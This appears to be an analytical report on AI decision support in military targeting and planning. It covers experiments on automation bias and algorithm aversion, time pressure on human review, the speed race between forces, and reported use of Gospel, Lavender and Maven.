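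However, errors that occur together are easier to find than scattered ones. If each check has an independent 50% chance of revealing an error, five checks on the bad day would miss the problem only 3% of the time. A few random checks every day can therefore be worthwhile even when the staff would accept each output under the rule, because checking one output also gives information about the others. These checks fail if the analysts use the same images as the software and the decoys fool them too.

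### Who answers for an unchecked output

Another objection concerns responsibility. *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (2023) argues that operators who approve an opaque system's decisions without knowing the reasons for them act as instruments of the system rather than exercising their own agency. Their only justification is that the AI made the decision. The paper favours systems that explain their outputs, so that operators can adopt good reasons as their own and reject bad ones.

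An officer who defers with care can give a better justification, which is that outputs of this kind have been right 98 times in 100, none of Lange's warning signs was present, and a check would have taken time from something more urgent. These are reasons to trust the system, not to strike the target, but people often rely on human experts for similar reasons. In *AI and the Expert* (2024), the philosopher Amber Ross compares opaque AI with trained human experts, whose judgments can also be opaque.

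This reply depends on the officer knowing the error rate. Without that knowledge, the officer can say little more than that the AI recommended the strike, and the objection holds.

Unlike software, a human expert can also answer for a mistake. Wood and Rebera argue that AI can take over the functions of a role but not its responsibility, which always passes to other people. They want armed forces to manage this redistribution explicitly. A commander who orders a staff to accept a class of outputs unchecked would then answer for the 20 errors per 1,000 that the order allows, and an analyst who sees a warning sign and ignores it would answer for that.

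Accepting an output unchecked saves the headquarters time, but people near the targets bear much of the loss when the output is wrong. A commander who counts only the wasted missile will set the loss, *L*, far too low and check too little.

### Track records for objects and for plans

When software identifies objects, analysts can estimate its error rate by comparing hundreds of its past labels with independent evidence. If 150 checks in a row reveal no error, analysts can reasonably conclude that the error rate on such cases is below 2%, because a system with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 150. This conclusion assumes that the checks would have revealed any errors and that the next cases resemble the old ones.

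Such a record is much harder to build for campaign plans. A system whose plans work only 55% of the time would still have a 5% chance of producing five successes in a row. Those successes would also be evidence about the next plan only if the earlier plans resembled it, and each was for a different campaign. No one can see how the rejected plans would have turned out, either.

Pfaff argues that without such a record, trust in a plan depends almost entirely on how closely the plan matches human experience. He warns that this can reinforce people's biases. An officer who judges plans by familiarity will tend to accept conventional mistakes and reject sound but unusual ideas.

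Forecasts of an enemy's intentions raise similar problems. Probasco and colleagues compare forecasts of human behaviour with weather forecasts, which draw on enormous amounts of data and well-understood physical laws but are reliable only about a week ahead. For an event such as an uprising, there are at most a few hundred past cases to learn from. They also cite a 2022 review which found that few tactical or operational military models, other than those based on physics, had been adequately validated.

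Track records can still help with some predictions. Software can predict where a ballistic missile will land because the missile obeys known physical laws. Repeated short-term forecasts about an enemy can also build up a record. If software predicts every evening whether each enemy battalion will move by morning, a staff can soon compare hundreds of forecasts with what happened. The record remains useful until the enemy changes its habits.

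The wording of a forecast can help officers judge what supports it. Probasco and colleagues contrast a system that reports a 90% chance of an uprising with one that reports that unrest followed the same indicators in 90% of past cases. The second wording prompts an officer to ask how many past cases there were and whether they resemble the present one. Nine out of ten cases and 900 out of 1,000 are both 90%, but the larger sample is much better evidence.

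An officer who receives a campaign plan usually cannot estimate *q*, and *d* is low because nobody can verify beforehand how the enemy will react. It makes more sense to check the parts of the plan that have definite answers. If a plan relies on ten facts, such as distances, fuel stocks and the range of a missile, and each has an independent 98% chance of being right, all ten will be right only 82% of the time. A staff that checks these facts thoroughly could raise this to nearly 100%. If the plan also assumes that the enemy will withdraw, the commander still has to decide whether to rely on that assumption.

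## How well people judge machine advice in experiments

Experiments can measure how well people accept good machine advice and reject bad advice. Typically, participants answer a question, see a machine's advice and decide whether to change their answer, and the researchers know when the advice is wrong. Decision support extends what a headquarters can do if people mostly take good advice and refuse bad advice. If they can't tell the two apart, their judgement becomes the limit, however good the software is.

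### What each mistake costs

Automation bias can make people abandon a right answer for wrong advice, and algorithm aversion can make them keep a wrong answer despite right advice. If both mistakes are equally harmful, always rejecting the advice does more damage than always following it once the software is more accurate than the person. Suppose that analysts answer yes-or-no questions correctly 84% of the time and software 60%, the rates from the 2024 figures on Maven, and that their errors are independent. An analyst who always followed the software would abandon a right answer in about 34 of every 100 cases, while one who never did would reject a useful correction in about 10. If the software improved to 95%, those figures would be about 4 and 15.

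The standard example of people rejecting machine advice is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the opposite failure. The normal practice with the Patriot air-defence missile was to default to its automated settings, and in 2003 errors in its tracking and identification systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people. These cases don't show how often crews make either mistake.

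### The West Point experiment

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report what they call the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They thought officers who feel outpaced by a fast battlefield and know little about how AI works might rely on it too heavily. But they also thought cadets might be less prone to this, because West Point teaches them about both AI and high-stakes decisions, and they expect to use such systems in combat.

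In May 2025, the director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets and offered them a little course credit to take part. The 236 who completed the survey had to say whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. A guide showed them three features to check: wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they identified ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. Something always hid part of the aircraft, and in the five harder rounds it could hide one of the three features completely.

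In eight of the nine conditions, a supposed team member offered a recommendation after the participant answered. The survey described this adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right. Participants then saw their first answer again and could keep it or change it. In the ninth condition, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

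For comparison, the researchers took 702 civilians from a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. They chose people aged 25 or under who had attended university. The main results cover AI advice in the easier rounds:

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
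| Did not switch when the advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted rate of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The difference in how often people followed wrong advice is unlikely to be due to chance. It is evidence against the fear that officers will approve whatever a machine proposes, and so gives some support to the view that AI extends capacity. But the percentages need explaining because they have different denominators.

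### What the percentages count

The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the trials analysed, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could make this mistake. The advice was wrong in about half the trials, and counting only those roughly doubles the rates. The predicted rates in the last row come from a regression that is limited to them and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it. By this estimate, cadets followed wrong advice about one time in twelve, and civilians between one time in six and one in five. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians. They don't overlap, but they are wide enough to leave the size of the difference uncertain.

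Even these rates understate how often people gave in to wrong advice that contradicted them, because the rates include cases where the participant had already chosen the wrong answer that the advice recommended and so could not switch to it.

The 45% figure is harder to interpret. The study counted participants as following advice only if they switched their answer, and coded a failure to switch as algorithm aversion whenever the advice was right. The count therefore appears to include cadets who had no reason to switch because they had already identified the aircraft correctly and the AI agreed. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions offered AI advice, so the design should produce about 524 trials with AI advice for the cadets and 1,560 for the civilians. The actual totals, 516 and 1,592, are close to these, and would be much smaller if the analysis had kept only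 the trials in which the AI disagreed with the participant.

About 258 of the cadets' trials would then have had correct advice, and the study coded 229 of them, almost nine in ten, as aversion. During practice, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly. If their first answers in the easier rounds were equally good, then in about 200 of those 229 trials they were keeping an answer that the AI had just confirmed. Their true rate of refusing good advice could therefore be far below 45%. The measure also can't go much above 50%, the share of trials with correct advice, so the similar scores don't show that cadets and civilians are equally averse. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge that the measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

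It is also unclear how often a sensible participant should have switched. The advice was right only about half the time, so the best policy was to ignore it. But the participants didn't know this, and half of the advisers were described as extensively tested. The civilians had got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so many of them had good reason, given what they knew, to switch whenever a well-tested adviser disagreed with them. Whether keeping their own answer was good judgement or stubbornness therefore depends on whether it is judged by the advice's real accuracy or by what they had been told about it.

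### Explaining the cadets' advantage

The cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made almost no difference to them. The young civilians responded to neither the testing status nor the type of adviser. An officer with calibrated trust should react to evidence of testing, although in this experiment the description was unrelated to the real accuracy of the advice.

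Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think that military education may explain the cadets' better performance. The cadets knew more about AI. About 14% answered both of the survey's quiz questions on the subject correctly, compared with 0.3% of the original 9,000 civilians. They were also more sceptical of it. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people, while civilians who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points. Yet in the regression, neither background in AI nor attitudes to it predicted who would follow wrong advice. If education made the difference, it may have helped through practice in making decisions rather than lessons about AI.

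The three years between the surveys are another possible explanation. The civilians took part in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot that gives fluent but false answers. By May 2025 many cadets would have had that experience. The researchers reply that identifying an aircraft takes no technical knowledge and that the average person still knows little about AI. Those points bear more on participants' ability to do the task than on their willingness to doubt a machine. The groups also differed in nationality, and only the cadets were volunteers from a single course. Running the task with American students outside the military in the same year would better test what West Point adds.

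The results also apply only to situations in which people could check the advice. The researchers left the harder rounds out of this analysis because a feature was hidden and participants couldn't verify the answer from the picture. An officer who receives a ranked list of targets often can't verify it either. The experiment also couldn't detect errors of omission, such as failing to notice a threat because the software raised no alert. Such errors may go unnoticed when software searches more imagery than people can look at.

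Finally, the study can't show how time pressure affects judgement. Every participant worked under time limits, which varied along with how much of the aircraft was visible. If people made more mistakes in the harder rounds, the cause could be the shorter time, the more limited view of the aircraft or both.

### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn used the nine-country survey to test whether people who know more about AI rely on it more. They expected that people who know nothing about AI would distrust it, those who know a little would be overconfident, and those who know a lot would rely on it about as much as they should. They scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience.

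The results followed this pattern. After AI advice, the predicted chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle of the range and 16% for those with the most. For familiarity alone, the chance rose more steeply, from 19% to 29%, before falling to 22%. People who had got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

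Half of the advice was right, so a person who rarely spots the right aircraft should switch more often than an expert, and frequent switching alone doesn't show automation bias. The share of counted switches that went from a wrong answer to a right one is better evidence. Among people who had done poorly in practice, that share was about half for those with little background in AI, which is what someone who was guessing would get by switching blindly. It was nearly 70% for those with the most background. Knowing about AI therefore went with better use of it, at least among people who were weak at the task.

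The survey did not randomly assign respondents' AI background, so those with more of it may have differed in other ways. Few respondents scored near the top of the index. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31, and the highest score was 0.86. If the curve is real, it is a concern for an army that is rapidly expanding access to Maven. Most of the new users probably know something about AI but much less than its developers do, and the survey found the highest reliance at that level of knowledge.

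### Working against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues varied time pressure directly. Members of the public played doctors who used a set of logical rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. An acceptable choice earned half a point, so someone who copied every recommendation would have scored 70%.

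In their first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. The timers produced no clear increase in reliance on advice that appeared with the question. But people who had once worked against the clock kept working quickly after the timers disappeared, which blurred the comparison. The second experiment therefore gave each of 316 people either timers throughout or none at all. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's advice with the question, and some had to answer before seeing the advice. (A further group received a mixture.)

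| | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per question, no timer | Seconds per question, timer | Matched the AI's poor advice, no timer | Matched the AI's poor advice, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice shown with the question | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first, then advice | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

When people saw the AI's advice from the start, time pressure raised how often they matched its wrong or second-best answers from 41% to 59%. This is the clearest experimental sign that haste weakens human checking, and it favours the view that AI moves the limits on rational decisions to the people who judge its outputs.

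The same table contains good evidence that AI advice extends people's capacity to make decisions. Time pressure cut the score of people working alone by 15 points, but the score of those with AI advice by only three. Based on average scores and times, people under time pressure earned about 1.1 points a minute with the advice and 0.7 without it, a gain of roughly 56%. Without a timer, the gain was about 32%. The AI was therefore most useful under time pressure, which was also when people checked it least. The group without AI was small, so these gains are approximate.

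People under time pressure spent 41 seconds per question and scored 74%. Copying every AI recommendation would have scored 70% in a few seconds per question, so human attention added rather little for the time it took. Swaroop and colleagues split the participants by how often their answers had matched poor advice. The half who matched it less often scored higher than either the AI alone or people working alone, while the other half generally did no better than the AI. Participants tended to stay in the same half from the first ten minutes to the last ten. A headquarters might therefore benefit much more from the software on some shifts than on others, depending on who is using it.

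Whether people see the advice before or after forming their own answer seems to matter as much as time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues also summarise work by Cao and colleagues, who found that giving people less time before their first answer did not consistently increase reliance on AI, and that giving them less time to reconsider after seeing the advice usually reduced it. A plausible explanation is that hurried people keep the first answer they encounter, which is their own if they answer before seeing the advice and the machine's if the advice comes first. The West Point participants always answered first, but an officer who opens a list of targets already ranked by software sees the machine's answer first. Officers doing that kind of work may therefore follow bad advice more often than the West Point participants did.

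Choosing medicines for aliens is very different from choosing targets, and these participants had no expertise to rely on. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a similar effect in pathology, where people assess tissue samples. Under time pressure, the average weight they gave AI advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54. The increase was modest, and the comparison covered only 28 people. Those with more clinical experience relied on the AI less, which suggests that expertise offers some protection.

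### Serving officers and higher stakes

In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment outside the military, participants with more at stake deliberated for longer but also tended to defer more often to an AI that was wrong. The increase in deference was a trend rather than a firm result, but it suggests that a person can spend extra time becoming convinced by the machine.

In the largest recent study, by contrast, military personnel were reluctant to rely on AI advice. *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026) tested 2,015 Israeli personnel with a replica of an AI system used in military targeting. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. Features that explained the recommendations reduced the aversion.

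Some of this reluctance may be sensible, since a mistaken strike does more harm when many civilians are at risk. Refusing a recommendation is a mistake if it was good enough to accept even after counting that harm. Either way, the software's speed helps the headquarters little if officers won't act on its output. The Israeli result therefore also fits the view that the limit moves to people, although here officers resist the software's advice, while critics of AI targeting usually fear that they will accept it too readily.

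American officers' stated attitudes are similarly cautious. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer rated their trust in a new military AI technology in nine invented scenarios from a large war. The scenarios varied nine features at random, including the technology's precision, its autonomy, its purpose and the civilian deaths that resulted. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature contributes to people's answers. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), which appears to describe the same survey, reports nearly 100 responses.

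On a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), the officers' average trust was 0.70 for technologies with the highest precision and 0.59 for those with moderate precision. They trusted systems that shared control with people (0.68) more than fully autonomous ones (0.59), and trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for carrying out strikes. Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust, which fell to an average of 0.47, slightly below the midpoint, at the highest level of deaths. International regulation increased trust, but adoption of the same technology by China or Russia made no clear difference.

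The officers' trust rose with precision, as one would hope, but they were rating a description that included the results. Someone who receives a recommendation in a war doesn't yet know how many people will die if they accept it. The officers also never had to act on their ratings. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, argues that officers may approve systems they don't trust. A cautious survey answer is therefore poor evidence that an officer would refuse a recommendation in a headquarters that expects people to use the system.

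Experiments on individuals also leave out the orders they work under. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out that if procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders, not with the operator's psychology. In the case of Israel's Lavender system, they think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of the system reflected the confidence levels its commanders had chosen to accept. Well-calibrated officers would not prevent errors that result from such command decisions.

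### A flawed plan in a wargame

Unlike identifying an aircraft, planning a campaign has no right answer that a person can find by looking, and there is less experimental evidence about it. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which staffs used the Donovan planning platform, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In one game, about operations in the Pacific, the organisers asked a team to begin without AI. As soon as the rules allowed, the team asked Donovan, the AI system, for a solution. Its plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team realised this about thirty minutes into play, but one member still defended the plan, saying "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the plan anchored the team, meaning that the players started from it and adjusted too little, and that the delay nearly made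 the team lose.

Checking that plan against the available resources was a problem with a definite answer, but it still took half an hour. If Donovan wrote the plan in a minute, most of the time between asking for a plan and knowing that it would fail went on human judgement, as we would expect if the shifted-limit view is right. However, the team did find the fault. People also become attached to bad plans they have written themselves, and the account doesn't give the time a team without AI would have taken to produce and reject a comparable plan.

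The other exercise involved a Chinese cyberattack. Army strategists in training wrote proposals for American policy, and none of them considered Taiwan. Donovan's output didn't mention it either. Wilcox and Metcalf attribute the model's omission to its dependence on patterns in its data, but the lead facilitator had noticed that students' proposals had left Taiwan out ever since it disappeared from the news. The AI therefore failed to correct a human oversight but did not cause it. For a commander the result is much the same, because agreement between staff and software would look like confirmation. The students did resist the AI's advice on one point, making their final proposal far less aggressive than its initial recommendation.

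Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o is far behind the models of late 2026. A current model might well have detected the shortage of resources. But the team member's reason for trusting the plan would have been no better, and people will have more occasions to give that reason when the model is better.

### When the machine is nearly always right

As software improves, its remaining errors may become harder to catch. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Occasional failures give people a reason to keep checking the system, which they gradually stop doing if they never see it fail.

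A more accurate system can still be safer even if its users catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one system is right 90% of the time and its users catch 60% of its errors, so four errors get through in every 100 outputs. If a second system is right 99% of the time and its complacent users catch only 20% of its errors, fewer than one gets through in every 100 outputs. Each of the second system's errors is twice as likely to escape notice, but it makes only a tenth as many.

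The danger arises when conditions change. If the enemy introduces a new decoy that makes every output wrong, users of the less reliable system would catch 60 errors in 100, and users of the more reliable one would catch 20. The more reliable system extends its headquarters' capacity on ordinary days, but its months of good performance also weaken the human check that the headquarters needs when the system fails.

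Neither the West Point study nor the nine-country survey could detect this effect, because their participants saw at most ten recommendations, about half of them wrong, and the cadets typically finished in 12 minutes. An officer who has approved several hundred correct identifications in a row has had far more time to get into the habit of approving them without checking.

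## Whether faster analysis leaves commanders more time to think

Officers might check machine outputs more carefully if the software gave them more time to do it. A machine that finishes in seconds what took a staff an hour could leave most of that hour for thinking. But a headquarters can also use the saved time to make more decisions, and then no decision gets more thought than before.

Suppose a targeting team works 600 minutes a day. If each decision takes *p* minutes to prepare and *t* minutes to deliberate, the team can make 600 / (*p* + *t*) decisions a day. At first *p* is 50 and *t* is 10, so the team makes ten. New software then cuts preparation to five minutes.

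| Use of the saved time | Decisions per day | Deliberation per decision | Total deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 10 | 10 minutes | 100 minutes |
| All of it on deliberation | 10 | 55 minutes | 550 minutes |
| Some on each | 20 | 25 minutes | 500 minutes |
| All of it on more decisions | 40 | 10 minutes | 400 minutes |
| Still more decisions | 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |

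The team can make twice as many decisions and still think two and a half times as long about each one. It spends less time thinking about each decision than before only if it makes more than 40 a day. At 100 a day, it spreads the original 100 minutes of thought over ten times as many decisions.

In the example, the same people prepare the analysis and deliberate, but in many headquarters analysts prepare it and a commander decides. Faster analysis then gives the commander more time to think only if there is a deadline, because the results arrive further ahead of it. Without a deadline, faster analysis only lengthens the queue of decisions waiting for the commander.

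Whether commanders gain time to think therefore depends largely on who sets the deadline. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes time pressure inherent in a situation from time pressure that a force creates for its own staff.

### Deadlines that the situation imposes

Time pressure is inherent in nuclear early warning, for example. A missile usually takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, and in that time officers have to decide whether the warning is real and leaders have to choose a response. The hope is that AI will process sensor data faster and leave leaders more time to choose.

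Amoroso and colleagues doubt that faster analysis would give commanders more time to think. A false alarm could start a nuclear war, so someone has to check every warning, and the check may use up the time the software saved. If software recognises a launch in two minutes instead of ten, but its output takes eight minutes longer to confirm than the old system's, leaders gain no time. If confirmation takes 12 minutes longer, they have four minutes less than before.

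Checking a system's output will probably be slow, because its average accuracy doesn't show whether it is right this time. Learning systems also make mistakes that no person would make, as researchers have shown by building inputs that fool them. And officers may be unable to find out quickly why a system issued a warning, because its processing is opaque.

The rarity of nuclear attacks makes the problem worse. Suppose a system assesses its data once a minute, never misses a real attack, and reports a false one once in every million assessments. It would raise a false alarm about every two years. If the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand per year, only about one alarm in 500 would be real.

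Lawyers disagree about whether a state may use force in self-defence when it honestly but wrongly believes it is under attack. According to Amoroso and colleagues, that debate has mostly concerned cyberattacks, where a mistake would do far less damage.

They show that checking could cancel out the time saved by faster analysis, but they have no measurements of how long checking would take. Existing warning systems need checks too, so only the additional checking time counts against AI. Software might also shorten the checks, for instance by comparing a radar track with satellite data in seconds. The case for AI in early warning therefore depends on whether it speeds up confirmation as well as detection.

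Missile defence imposes even shorter deadlines. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems of the 1980s could already engage incoming missiles automatically if operators switched that mode on. Summers (2026) points out in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that automated defences work within narrow limits that people set beforehand. People therefore deliberate before the attack, which is reasonable when the right response hardly varies, as with a missile about to hit a ship. Deciding in advance suits nuclear retaliation badly, because the right response depends on who attacked, with what and why.

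### Deadlines that a force sets for itself

The main example of self-created pressure is Israel's use of Gospel and Lavender in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to bomb, while Lavender marks people as suspected militants. Amoroso and colleagues rely on investigations by the magazines +972 and Local Call, whose anonymous sources served in the Israeli military.

According to these sources, automation raised the number of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day, a more than 700-fold increase. Part of the increase may reflect the shift from quieter years to all-out war. Officers still had to approve each target. One source compared the work to a factory and said "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Another said he normally spent about 20 seconds on a target that Lavender had marked, just long enough to confirm that the target was a man.

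Reports conflict on how typical this was, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin doubt the early accounts of reviews lasting only seconds. An officer could also describe his own habits accurately even if most of his colleagues didn't share them.

Gospel reportedly produced 100 targets a day. Ten officers each working eight hours a day could have spent 48 minutes on each target, so that output alone did not force anyone into 20-second reviews. Lavender's lists of people may have been much longer. But if the reviews were that short, the likelier causes are how many officers the army assigned and how it judged them. Amoroso and colleagues also blame pressure from superiors.

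What a check covers matters as much as how long it takes. According to the same reporting, about 10% of the people Lavender marked were marked in error, including some with only a loose connection to a militant group or none. Confirming that the target is a man catches an error only when the person is a woman. If 95 of every 100 wrongly marked people were men, this check would catch five of the errors, even if it took 20 minutes.

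Fear of blame may also discourage officers from rejecting a recommendation. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an officer who wrongly overrules the software will take the blame, while one who approves a bad target can blame the software. More time to think would not remove that incentive.

Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the practice broke the legal duty to take precautions in attack. Their conclusion depends on the accuracy of the reporting they rely on. If most reviews were in fact longer and looked at more than the target's sex, the legal case would be weaker, though a known error rate of 10% would still need an explanation.

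### The speed race

An army might spend less time deliberating because it fears being slower than its opponent. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told KTVZ that AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders must go through Boyd's loop. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in spring 2026 that "we absolutely have to stay ahead", according to Lee (2026), in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*.

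Game theory can show how this fear might leave both sides worse off. Suppose two opponents each choose between deciding slowly, with careful deliberation, and deciding fast. If both are slow, each gets a payoff of 3. Haste costs a side 1, because it makes worse decisions. Being faster than the opponent is worth 2, and being slower costs 2. The numbers are invented, and the first in each cell is side A's payoff:

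| | B decides slowly | B decides fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A decides slowly** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A decides fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is slow, A gets 4 by being fast and 3 by being slow. If B is fast, A gets 2 by being fast and 1 by being slow. A therefore does better by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up fast and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had stayed slow. Both have given up deliberation without gaining an advantage over the other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

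The two sides could agree to stay slow, but verifying how long the other side's officers deliberate is much harder than counting its missiles. Amoroso and colleagues would prefer a treaty, with national doctrine and military manuals as the second-best option. If one side slowed down alone, its payoff in this game would drop from 2 to 1, so it would be worse off unless the real payoffs are different.

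The game also assumes that speed always reduces deliberation, but the team with 600 minutes a day could go from ten decisions to 40 and still deliberate for ten minutes on each. As long as the extra speed comes entirely from quicker preparation, both sides can be fast and keep their payoff of 3. Their payoffs fall only when competition pushes them to go faster than the software's time savings allow.

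The race to act faster than an adversary also doesn't explain Gaza well. Hamas had nothing like Israel's capacity to generate and strike targets, and the sources described pressure from their own superiors. Officers who are rewarded for the volume of targets can end up deliberating less even when they have no rival to keep up with.

### When waiting costs little

Many military decisions don't reward speed. Suppose being faster than the opponent adds only 0.5 to a side's payoff, and being slower subtracts only 0.5. A side that speeds up alone now gets 2.5 instead of 3, and one that stays slow against a fast opponent gets 2.5 instead of 2. Each side does better by staying slow, whatever the other does.

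Speed is of little use against a bridge or a barracks, which will usually still be there tomorrow. Summers describes another kind of question that speed does little to help answer. In British targeting, a legal adviser says whether a strike *could* comply with international law, and a policy adviser says whether the force *should* carry it out. A lawful strike may still anger a country whose support a peace settlement needs, divide a coalition, or lose the cooperation of local people who provide intelligence. An answer in seconds helps little here because those consequences take weeks or months to appear.

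A much stronger force also loses little by waiting. If it loses only 0.5 by being slower, it should stay slow even when its weaker opponent speeds up. The United States was in roughly this position against Iran, but not for every target. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that Iranian drones and missiles struck at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in the first days of the war. A crew that is about to fire a missile has to be stopped within minutes, however strong the other side is. A commander can treat such crews as urgent targets and still take a day to decide whether to strike a headquarters building.

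Sometimes the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. In a crisis between nuclear powers, a side might gain only 0.5 by being faster than its opponent but still lose 2 by being slower. Each side then prefers to match the speed it expects from the other, because being slow against a slow opponent is worth 3 rather than 2.5, and being fast against a fast one is worth 2 rather than 1. Reassurance could work here, since neither side gains by breaking an agreement to stay slow if the other keeps it.

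The speed race is therefore a good model of duels between missile launchers and the forces hunting them, but a poor model of decisions about fixed targets or about whether to fight at all. An army that makes every decision as fast as a duel requires loses time to deliberate on these other decisions and gains no advantage from rushing them.

### The pace of the campaign against Iran

According to CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war. That is one every 86 seconds. The White House counted 13,000 targets in 38 days, which implies an average of about 320 a day after the first day, or about a third of the first day's total.

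The first day may be the least informative about hurried decisions, even though it sounds the most alarming. A force that starts a war can spend weeks choosing and reviewing its opening targets. The later days are more informative because by then staffs were also finding new targets and assessing earlier strikes.

The number of strikes does not show how long anyone thought about each one, because the Pentagon has not said how many people approved targets. If 20 teams shared the reviews around the clock, each target could have had 29 minutes of review on the first day and about an hour and a half on later days. With five teams, each could have had seven minutes on the first day and 22 minutes on later days.

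Official statements describe how fast the system works rather than how fast officers do. Admiral Cooper said in March that AI tools can turn work that took "hours, and sometimes even days, into seconds", in a statement that Democracy Now! broadcast. Stanley told the subcommittee in May that Maven had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said in that statement that the time needed to synchronise targeting across US Central Command had fallen from weeks to hours. If coordination still takes hours, the figures in seconds must cover only some steps of the decision. None of these figures shows how carefully officers review the system's output.

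Some of the saved time seems to have gone into handling more targets. Stanley credited the software with the 13,000 targets and contrasted the campaign with Iraq and Afghanistan, where expanding operations meant adding people. He gave no figure for time spent on deliberation.

Having more targets can also change the decisions a commander faces. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, counts the faster recommendation of lawful targets among AI's main effects. When analysts could find only a few lawful targets a day, their pace limited the bombing, whether or not anyone intended it to. If there are always more targets to strike, someone has to decide whether further strikes would help win the war, and reviewing each target does not involve that kind of deliberation.

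### Weighing civilian harm in a hurry

Time pressure may most impair judgments of proportionality. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A commander has to compare civilian lives with military gain, although the two have no common measure.

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) argues that AI decision support could reduce the proportionality judgment to a calculation. Armed forces already use casualty estimates, blast-radius calculations and risk tables. Some have also used a non-combatant casualty cutoff value, a number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike typically needs higher-level approval. Dorsey regards AI as the next step in this trend because it supplies such numbers faster and for many more targets. Commanders short of time may then accept the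 number in place of their own judgment.

Suppose the cutoff is five civilian deaths, and software estimates that each of two strikes will kill four civilians. One strike would stop a crew about to fire rockets at a town, and the other would kill a driver who delivers food to a barracks. Both are below the cutoff, but the second is much harder to justify. An officer with 20 minutes would probably ask what each strike would achieve, while one with a single minute might check only that four is less than five. In Simon's terms, the hurried officer would be satisficing, with a standard that omits the military advantage the law requires officers to weigh against civilian deaths.

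Dorsey's argument is legal and conceptual, and she does not measure how proportionality judgments change when people have less time. The timed experiment by Swaroop and colleagues supports her concern about deference, but its task was nothing like weighing lives.

Dorsey accepts that these systems can also help protect civilians. Quick estimates could show an officer that a smaller bomb would be enough, or that a strike at night would find fewer people nearby. People also made terrible mistakes without such software. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recall NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, both before Project Maven began.

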